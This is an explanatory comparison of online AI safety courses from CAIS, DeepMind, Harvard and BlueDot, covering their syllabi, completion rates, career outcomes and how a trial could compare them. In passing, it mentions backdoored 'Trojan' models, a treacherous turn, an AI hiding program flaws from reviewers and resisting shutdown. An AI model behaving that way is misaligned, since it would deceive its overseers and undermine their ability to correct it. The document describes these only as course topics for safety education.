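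CAIS begins its course with problems that researchers would recognise from their own work, because those who think human extinction through AI is science fiction might not come back after a first week spent reading about it. The syllabus for the facilitated run moves from recognising a stop sign in a blizzard to making sure that general AI systems pursue safe goals. The opening lecture mentions possible existential hazards, but the full argument for existential risk comes in the last section, and a student can do most of the coursework without accepting it.

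The section on hazard analysis teaches ideas from other industries that don't depend on existential risk either. It divides risk into a hazard, exposure to the hazard and vulnerability to it. The usual formula multiplies them:

risk ≈ hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If any of the factors falls to zero, so does the risk. A Trojan, for example, is a model that behaves normally until it receives a particular input, because somebody has poisoned its training data. The hidden behaviour is the hazard. A company reduces exposure by detecting that behaviour before release, and reduces vulnerability by keeping a backup system.

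Students in the CAIS course write code to detect Trojans. A security engineer could find this useful whatever she thinks about extinction, while CAIS values it mainly as preparation for detecting a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it can get away with harm. CAIS also gave the course the lectures, readings and assignments of a normal university course so that lecturers would be more likely to teach it. The final assignment encourages students to evaluate the safety arguments for themselves.

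The course leaves CAIS's main reason for teaching these techniques until the last section, so someone who drops out halfway will have learned some techniques but missed that reason. The techniques can also make AI systems more useful, and so speed up the development that worries CAIS. The lecture on how to minimize this side effect in safety research is also in the last section.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then recruited rather different people from those it had designed the course for. It advertised the spring 2023 facilitated run on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are more likely than most researchers to take existential risk seriously already, and it sought people who wanted a research career in AI safety. CAIS asked for five hours a week over eight weeks and offered $500, or $12.50 an hour, to everyone who finished. It presented the money as a way to remove financial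 barriers.

The course also attracted people without the expected background. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review by an oil and gas engineer who had never worked in machine learning. He watched the videos and looked through the review questions, and he especially valued the safety-engineering approach, which he knew from his own industry. This is only one review, but it suggests that the prerequisites matter more for the coding than for some of the lectures.

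CAIS called the course a beta version in 2022 and promised improvements over the following year. It later renamed the section on hazard analysis "safety engineering" and made the review of deep learning optional. CAIS used the Effective Altruism Forum to advertise another virtual run, from 12 June to 14 August 2023. No later run is known, and there is no sign of a thorough revision since. Much of the material predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The lectures on accident models and the mathematics of robustness should have aged least. Someone who wants to know how researchers test current models will need newer material.

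### The DeepMind short course

The DeepMind short course consists of 13 recorded talks and two exercises. The times in its outline add up to 77 minutes, two more than advertised.

| Part | Contents, with minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Opening talk (4) | 4 |
| The alignment problem | The path to superhuman abilities (5); planning and instrumental subgoals (7); exercise on subgoals (3); where misaligned goals come from (10); quiz on alignment failures (3) | 28 |
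| Technical approach | Overview (4); amplified oversight (6); robust training and monitoring (4); interpretability (5); safer design patterns (4); alignment stress tests (4) | 27 |
| Governance approach | Institutional approaches (7); frontier safety practices (4); dangerous capability evaluations (7) | 18 |

The guiding idea of the technical part is informed oversight: the people supervising an AI system should have the same information as the system. Suppose a system writes a program and has information showing that it contains a flaw. A reviewer who can't see the flaw may approve the program, and training would then reward the system for hiding problems. Amplified oversight helps the reviewer find such flaws, often by using other AI systems. Interpretability might reveal the same information through an examination of the model's internals. In a stress test, researchers look for cases where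 their safeguards fail.

Learners get a workbook, whose examples include the box-pushing robot, and a slide deck that an organiser could use to present the material to a group. The two exercises take only six minutes and are both in the part on the alignment problem. Learners therefore practise recognising how a system might acquire the wrong goal, but not judging whether DeepMind's remedies would work.

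### The CAIS Coursera course

*AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety newsletter that announced the Coursera course in October 2026, calls the course a free introduction to AI safety. The newsletter itself is for people without a technical background. The course's three modules cover AI's abilities, risks and governance.

Hendrycks recommends the course on the textbook's website but doesn't say there how long it takes, whether it has an assessment or whether it offers a certificate. Whether it is entirely free also needs checking, because some Coursera courses have free lessons but charge for the certificate. These details don't matter much to people who only want to learn, but those who need proof of study for an employer may want to check the enrolment page first.

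CAIS hasn't told Coursera learners what to do after the course, either. The same issue of the newsletter reports on Team Human, a public campaign led by more than 60 online creators for an international agreement to slow down AI. The newsletter's readers could support such a campaign or vote on the issue without working in AI safety. For them, a short course on risks and governance makes more sense than one with coding assignments. But CAIS's *Field Building Projects* lists educational resources among the organization's ways of encouraging newcomers to join the research community.

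### What 75 minutes and 65 hours can achieve

The CAIS facilitated course takes about five hours a week for 13 weeks, or 65 hours, 52 times as long as the DeepMind course. DeepMind's talk on amplified oversight lasts six minutes, enough for about 900 words at an ordinary speaking pace, or less than two pages of the CAIS textbook. That is enough time to explain what the method is for, but not to also cover the evidence, the main objections and a reply to them.

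After the DeepMind course, which takes an evening, an attentive viewer should be able to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, and tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. Viewers should also know whether the subject interests them enough to continue. Applying for a research post straight afterwards would make sense only for someone who already had the skills.

The facilitated course gives participants time to change their minds, since they can raise a doubt in one meeting, read about it and return to it the following week. At five hours a week, the last four weeks provide about 20 hours for a project, enough for a short report on a narrow question. The whole course takes 65 hours, which is less than two weeks of full-time work. That could help a historian see which of her skills are useful, but it isn't enough to make her an interpretability researcher.

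The longer course is also easier to abandon. Someone with a demanding job may finish 75 minutes of video but drop out of a cohort before its fourth week.

### Recruiting political scientists

CAIS used the facilitated course to bring experts from other fields into AI safety. On 17 May 2025, Edson invited academics and professionals in political science and international relations to apply, through the European Political Science Association's mailing list. He argued that economic and military uses of AI could upset the global balance of power and threaten peace, and that these experts could help shape international norms. The course ran from 23 June to 14 September, when many universities have no teaching.

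The next cohort, which Edson advertised that autumn, was less conveniently timed because it ran through the end of term and the Christmas holidays.

Both notices described Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI, which develops advanced AI models, and to Scale AI, which supplies data and services to AI developers. The May notice also credited him with MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Political scientists might care more about the advisory roles, since the course covers how companies should be governed.

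These experts would already know part of the syllabus. An international relations scholar has probably taught the prisoner's dilemma and read Schelling and Fearon, so much of the textbook's longest chapter, on collective action problems, would be familiar. The chapters on how AI works and on making single systems safe would be new. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety considered an advanced track for people who already knew the basics of AI and its risks, but it didn't mention one for people who could skip the game theory.

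A mixed group would partly make up for this. The political scientist could explain why states break agreements, and an engineer could explain what inspectors could detect in a data centre. CAIS promised participants a range of expertise and viewpoints, but it also planned to group them by experience. If experience means knowledge of AI, the political scientist could end up among beginners, with only the facilitator to answer technical questions.

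The notices show whom CAIS wanted, not who came. CAIS doesn't seem to have published how many political scientists applied or finished.

### Harvard's CS 2881R

Harvard's graduate course on AI safety, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), is a borderline case of an online introduction. Admission is selective, and students must attend in person, be comfortable with proofs and be able to train a basic neural network. Barak planned 13 Thursday classes of 2 hours 45 minutes each, almost 36 hours in all. Anyone can read the syllabus, though, and he intended to publish recordings of the lectures where possible.

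The course covers a wider range of topics than Introduction to ML Safety. Besides jailbreaks, interpretability and deception, the 2025 schedule included economic effects, with OpenAI's chief economist as guest lecturer, and military and surveillance uses. Students also presented experiments. For example, Barak proposed fine-tuning a model on the outputs of another model with a "good persona" and then testing whether its behaviour changed on other tasks. Someone at home could try this with modest equipment, but would have no teaching fellow to ask if the results were confusing. The recordings may also miss discussions and whiteboard work, because a fixed camera films the room.

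Barak also works at OpenAI and warned students about the possible conflict of interest. He said he would count it as a success if they went into AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. This aim is broader than DeepMind's invitation to join its own team. The public materials work best as a recent supplement for people who already know machine learning and are a poor starting point for anyone else.

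### Language, time zones, selection and certificates

All five courses are in English. Automatic subtitles can help with recorded lectures but not with a two-hour discussion. People who want to discuss the subject in another language mostly depend on local groups, such as the one in Montréal, which reads in English but allows discussion in French, or the Russian-speaking group that has taught from the Atlas.

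Time zones affect only live courses. The Center for AI Safety accepted applicants from anywhere in the world and scheduled meetings around their free time. Even so, a summer meeting at 7 a.m. in San Francisco is at 4 p.m. in Berlin and 10 p.m. in Singapore. Participants also needed a webcam, a reliable internet connection and at least five free hours a week. These requirements can exclude people even when a course costs nothing.

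Neither DeepMind nor CAIS selects learners for the self-paced courses. The facilitated course required an application, and those admitted could earn a free certificate. BlueDot's certificate for *AGI Strategy* is also free. Someone studying *Introduction to ML Safety* alone today gets no discussion group, doesn't receive the $500, and has nobody to mark the assignments.

### Three readers choosing in December 2026

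A machine-learning engineer who has five hours a week and wants to find out whether safety research would suit her could watch the first two parts of the DeepMind course, which take 32 minutes, and then start Introduction to ML Safety. Without the weekly discussion, Introduction to ML Safety takes roughly three to five hours a week, or 24 to 40 hours in total. She can skip its review of deep learning and should try the Trojan assignment early, because she will learn more about the work from it than from another lecture. The course has no section on evaluations, so she should add the Atlas chapter on them and some of Harvard's recent recordings. If she then wants a job in the field, BlueDot's technical course is a better next step than more study alone, because its staff introduce promising participants to employers.

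A civil servant who has to advise on AI policy needs less mathematics and more argument. The CAIS facilitated course would probably have suited him best, but CAIS has not announced an intake. He could begin with the CAIS Coursera course and then watch DeepMind's 18 minutes on governance. Both organisations have a stake in AI policy, since CAIS campaigns for stricter control of AI companies and Google DeepMind belongs to one. For discussion and a certificate, he could then apply for BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*, or for its governance course if he already knows the basic arguments. He would still need a current guide to his own country's law.

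A course that needs no application suits a curious person with one free evening. BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI* is free, self-paced and meant for anyone new to AI. Its page gives the length as 90 minutes, although BlueDot has also listed it as two hours. It is the better choice for someone who has hardly read about AI, while the DeepMind course is better for someone who already follows the news and wants to know why researchers worry about misaligned goals. One evening is enough for some of both, since BlueDot's course and the first two parts of DeepMind's take about two hours in total, or two and a half if the longer estimate is right.

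## What is known about the courses' results

None of this advice rests on proof that one course works better than another, because nobody seems to have compared them directly. Course makers do publish numbers, which measure four different things:

- Reach is the number of people who took a course or used its material.
- Completion is the share of people who finished, by whatever rule the course maker uses.
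- Learning is what people know or can do after a course that they didn't know or couldn't do before.
- Counterfactual effect on careers is the difference between the work people do after a course and the work they would have done without it.

A course can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, many people may watch a video without learning anything from it, and a seminar may change the careers of those who finish it even if half its members drop out.

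### How many people the courses reach

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2024) reported 240 participants in the first year of its facilitated course. On 27 June 2025 Smith, a programme manager there, said CAIS had taught over 500 people. Its summer cohort had started only four days earlier, so some of the 500 may have attended only one meeting.

The AI Safety Atlas team counts students in courses run by others, listing about 100 a year at the two écoles normales supérieures, 30 to 50 in each cohort at the University of British Columbia, and more than 550 a year in AI safety groups. The last figure combines 250 people at ML4Good's camps and over 300 in AI Safety Collab's course in the second quarter of 2025. The team also projects 7,300 independent readers a year, based on its web traffic.

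According to its Better Futures Fellowship page, AI Safety Collab has had 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over its 11 rounds. The Atlas team also counts some of these people, so the two totals can't be added. The Atlas team's 300 may be too high, because in spring 2025 AI Safety Collab accepted 312 people but placed only 236 in groups, and those on the policy track used BlueDot's readings.

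The spring 2025 figures come from a report by AIS Collab Germany. Applications had risen from 83 to 372 since summer 2024, acceptances from 82 to 312, and active participants from 60 to 236. This is about fourfold growth, though AIS Collab Germany claims roughly fivefold. The reported share of accepted people who became active rose from 73% to 76%, but this may not be a real improvement, because the definition of "active" changed from attending at least one session in 2024 to having a place in a group in 2025. Some people with a place may never have attended.

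CAIS, the Atlas and AI Safety Collab together claim about 2,500 students, counting shared students twice, though the CAIS and Atlas figures date from around mid-2025. BlueDot Impact is much larger, and reports training 900 people in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total. There seem to be no public enrolment figures for the CAIS Coursera course or the DeepMind short course.

### How many people finish

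Each row of the table uses the course maker's own measure of completion. The last two courses are about AI in general and are included for comparison.

| Course | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's forerunner, summer 2021 | 168 accepted | 71% attended at least three quarters of the discussions |
| ML Safety Scholars, summer 2022 | 104 who graduated or dropped out | 61% graduated |
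| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 63 who came at least once | 48% completed |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 60 who came at least once | 63% completed |
| BlueDot's alignment course, June 2024 | Participants | 67% attended session 8; 50% submitted a project |
| University of Texas at Austin, autumn 2023 | 387 at the busiest live lecture | Live audience later fell to 170, or 44% |
| UNESCO's course for teachers, first two editions | Over 33,000 registered | Retention of over 34% |

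*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives BlueDot's figures for 2024. Attendance at session 8 was slightly lower in the June round than in March, when it was 71%, perhaps because BlueDot had made the course a week longer. The share of participants who submitted projects rose from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June. For the June round, BlueDot kept people in the same group for the project phase, gave them templates and had them set weekly goals. Jones thinks these changes helped but can't tell which of them mattered. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, so 28% of all participants submitted a project with that rating.

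Completion rates depend heavily on who is counted and how completion is defined. In the winter of 2023, 118 people applied to AIS Collab Germany, 63 came at least once and 30 completed the course, which is 48% of those who came and 25% of those who applied. Fewer than five people submitted a project, which CAIS requires for a certificate, so by that rule fewer than 8% of those who came would have completed the course.

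CAIS doesn't appear to have published a completion rate for its facilitated course, but it did publish figures for ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week summer programme that included Introduction to ML Safety. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out, although CAIS paid a stipend of $4,500. CAIS had told applicants to expect 30 to 40 hours of work a week, but many thought this was an exaggeration. Women's odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times men's, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12, and women more often gave other commitments, health or family as a reason. Woodside, who managed the programme and wrote the retrospective, thought he should have offered extensions more actively and followed up with students who were falling behind.

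The Texas course gives some evidence on whether people get through more of a course when they take it for credit. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 weekly online lectures for which 788 people signed up. Of these, 132 were undergraduates taking the course for credit, and the rest were not graded. Among those who answered the final survey, 87% of the credit students said they had engaged with more than half the material, against 63% of the others. About three quarters of the credit students answered the survey, which counted towards their grade. Only about 7% of the others did, and they were presumably among the keenest, so the real gap was probably wider.

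This doesn't test cohorts against self-paced study, because a grade puts a different kind of pressure on people than a discussion group does, and students who choose to take a course for credit may be more committed from the start. Comparing BlueDot's 67% with UNESCO's 34% doesn't test it either. BlueDot chose its participants from a pool of applicants, while UNESCO's course was free and open to anyone working with young people, according to EdexLive. Some of the people who registered for it may only have wanted to see what it was like.

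### What people learn

ML Safety Scholars is the only programme in the table that used CAIS material and had a final exam. Woodside reports that students mostly did well on deep learning and that their exam results and written work suggested some grasp of safety research. He estimates that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three, because the deep learning took so long. Without scores from before the programme, the exam can't show how much of this knowledge was new. Coursework would be unreliable evidence of what students learned, since CAIS suspected 19 of them of plagiarism.

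Changes of opinion are easier to measure but are not the same as learning. In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think the problem was less important. A persuasive course could produce this result even if its arguments were bad. Woodside wrote that he would include more counterarguments if he ran the programme again.

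BlueDot added comprehension exercises to its June 2024 course, and participants marked their own answers. Staff also interviewed participants and read their projects. Jones concluded from this evidence that participants picked up knowledge very well, and most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. He was less satisfied with their critical thinking, writing and judgement of research ideas, where he called BlueDot's performance "okay, but not excellent". BlueDot deserves credit for publishing this, but the judgement is subjective and comes from the people who ran the course.

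Course makers more often publish ratings, which are a poor measure of how much participants learn. In the BlueDot course, the readings for the mechanistic interpretability session were rated highest, but the session also drew the most complaints because several people found it too hard.

Ratings also tend to leave out people who quit. Suppose ten people start a course, five finish and rate it 9 out of 10, and the five who left would have rated it 5. The published average would be 9, but the average for all ten would be 7. UNESCO's course for teachers has a rating of 9.61 for academic quality and retained about a third of its participants.

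AI Safety Collab's average recommendation score is 8.97 out of 10 across its 11 rounds, but its organisers don't give a response rate. AIS Collab Germany reported response numbers for its two early rounds. The score was about 7.8 in one, where 18 of 63 participants responded, and about 7 in the other, where 8 of 60 did. The course may have improved a great deal since then, or mainly satisfied participants may have answered the later surveys.

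### What happens to people's careers

BlueDot has published the fullest evaluation of careers. In 2022 it received 450 applications for its alignment course and made 342 offers. Two years later it looked up the people it had accepted, searched their public profiles for work on AI safety, and sent them a survey. It compared the results with the plans in their original applications and found 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time:

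- 18 had already worked on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them.
- 85 had wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot believes the course helped them do so sooner or do better work.
- 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

BlueDot says the 123 are 37% of the people it accepted, which would imply that it accepted about 332. The share is 36% if all 342 offers are counted. The counterfactual share is much smaller, at about 6% of either total, and it is lower still if BlueDot is right about only "most" of those 20 people.

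Even 6% may be too high, because interest in AI grew enormously between 2022 and 2024 and some of the 20 might have found the field anyway after trying ChatGPT. It could also be too low, because applicants have a reason to say they want to work in AI safety, and some of the 85 may have been less decided than they claimed. BlueDot's predecessors worried about this in 2021, so they asked participants about their earlier and current career intentions in a single survey at the end of the course, when nobody was competing for a place. On average, respondents said they had become 10% more likely to pursue a career in the field, but only 83 of 168 participants responded.

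BlueDot put the cost of the 2022 course at £440 per student. For 342 students, that is about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20 people. This calculation leaves out any benefit from bringing the other 85 into useful work a few months sooner.

BlueDot's follow-up doesn't cover whether someone else would have filled the jobs. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. If ten strong candidates want one research post, a course that helps one of them win it has mostly changed who gets the job. Checking the second condition would mean asking employers whom else they could have hired.

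Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, checked 17 training programmes in the field, including BlueDot but not the CAIS course, the Atlas or AI Safety Collab. None had published results with a comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot makes one of the weaker claims on its website, where it says that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define these roles or explain how it counted them. The detailed study of the 2022 course is better evidence, although BlueDot has since replaced that course.

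After the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had used in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and the organisers hope to add a comparison group for their next cohort. This may eventually provide some evidence about students who use the Atlas, but attending a camp is very different from reading the book alone.

The evidence on AI Safety Collab's effect on careers is limited to a few respondents' answers. About nine of the 18 respondents in winter 2023 and about two of the eight in summer 2024 said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. AIS Collab Germany calls these results indicative. Engaging with a subject is also a much smaller step than finding a job in it. CAIS doesn't seem to have published any career results for its facilitated course.

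An outside evaluator can help with some of these problems. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin studied a programme in which newcomers work on research projects. They estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and the evaluators disclosed that their company's directors had attended the camp. The study had no comparison group either, so the estimate still depends on judgements about what participants would have done without the camp.

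### An independent review of a course

Outsiders can also judge a course's content without tracking its students. In 2026, Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues reviewed a free US Department of Labor course in *Make America AI Ready*, a post on a Princeton University blog. The course is taught by text message and takes ten minutes a day for a week. The reviewers used six criteria: technical accuracy, framing and ideology, scope, commercial entanglements, agency and pedagogical quality.

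The reviewers praised the course for telling people to check what AI produces, but found that its advice on privacy was contradictory. Early lessons encourage people to enter their monthly expenses and medical symptoms into AI tools, but the last day's lesson warns them never to share medical records or income data. The reviewers also tested the quizzes with both right and wrong answers and got almost the same reply each time. They thought the course had very little on how employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people, considering that it came from a labour department.

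None of the courses compared here seems to have had a review of this kind. The closest is the oil and gas engineer's account of Introduction to ML Safety. A reviewer who checked the Atlas for accuracy would probably have noticed that the Biden order had been revoked. The criterion on commercial entanglements would be relevant to the DeepMind course, and the one on framing to the CAIS course. But Castleman and colleagues assessed the material and not the people who took it, so a course could meet all six criteria and still teach its students little.

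### How a trial could compare the courses

Even good figures on completion and careers wouldn't be enough to rank these courses, because the courses admit different people. CAIS took just over 100 of more than 450 applicants for ML Safety Scholars. BlueDot accepted 76% of applicants in 2022, and AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of 83 in summer 2024. A selective programme can have successful graduates even if it teaches them nothing. Applicants also differ, since someone who chooses to spend a summer learning deep learning is probably closer to a research career than someone who joins a weekly reading group.

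Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who only just got into a programme with those who only just missed. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. Organisers already have the application scores and could find most of the outcomes on public profiles, though they would need consent or another legal basis to use the data. One commenter objected that a programme may exist mainly for its best few participants, who are far from the admission cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that these participants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme.

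The method suits selective programmes, but it would not work for a course that rejects one applicant in 83 or for a textbook that anyone can open. It also compares taking a course with taking none, whereas a newcomer usually wants to know which of several courses to take.

Randomly assigning applicants to different programmes, which another commenter on the audit suggested, would answer that question better. Several course makers could share an application form on which people agreed to take whichever version they were assigned. Half would read the Atlas and half BlueDot's selected readings, for the same number of hours. Within each half, some would meet weekly with a facilitator and the others would study alone. The organisers could then separate the effect of the textbook from the effect of the group.

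Everyone would take a test before the course, at the end and six months later. People unconnected to any of the courses would write the questions, which might ask for an argument about AI risk and the best objection to it. The markers wouldn't know which version of the course each person had taken. The organisers would pay dropouts to take the tests too, and would count them in the group they had been randomly assigned to. They would also publish their measures and planned analysis before the course began, so that nobody could pick the most flattering result afterwards.

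The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the difference. By the usual standard, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the better version raised test scores by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 62% of the other group, the trial would need about 175 people on each side of a comparison. Each person would count in both the comparison of texts and the comparison of formats, so about 350 people who took the tests would be enough for both. AI Safety Collab placed 236 people in groups in one round, so two rounds might be enough.

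Careers would take far more people. For two groups in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ end up working on AI safety, the number needed in each group is roughly:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If BlueDot's estimate is right, about 36% of the people it accepted in 2022 ended up in the field, and about 30% would have done so anyway. A trial would need about 960 people in each group to detect that difference. A trial to distinguish between two courses with results of 36% and 34% would need about 8,900 people in each, or 17,800 in all, far more than BlueDot's published total of people trained since it began.

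Some organisers would object to any lottery. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme, argued in the discussion of the audit that advanced AI may be only a few years away and that every cohort matters. MATS pairs its fellows with volunteer mentors who want the strongest people available, so choosing at random could waste the mentors' time. The objection is weaker for an introductory course. If a trial assigned newcomers to different versions of the course, everyone would still take it, and the organisers would have test results within weeks.
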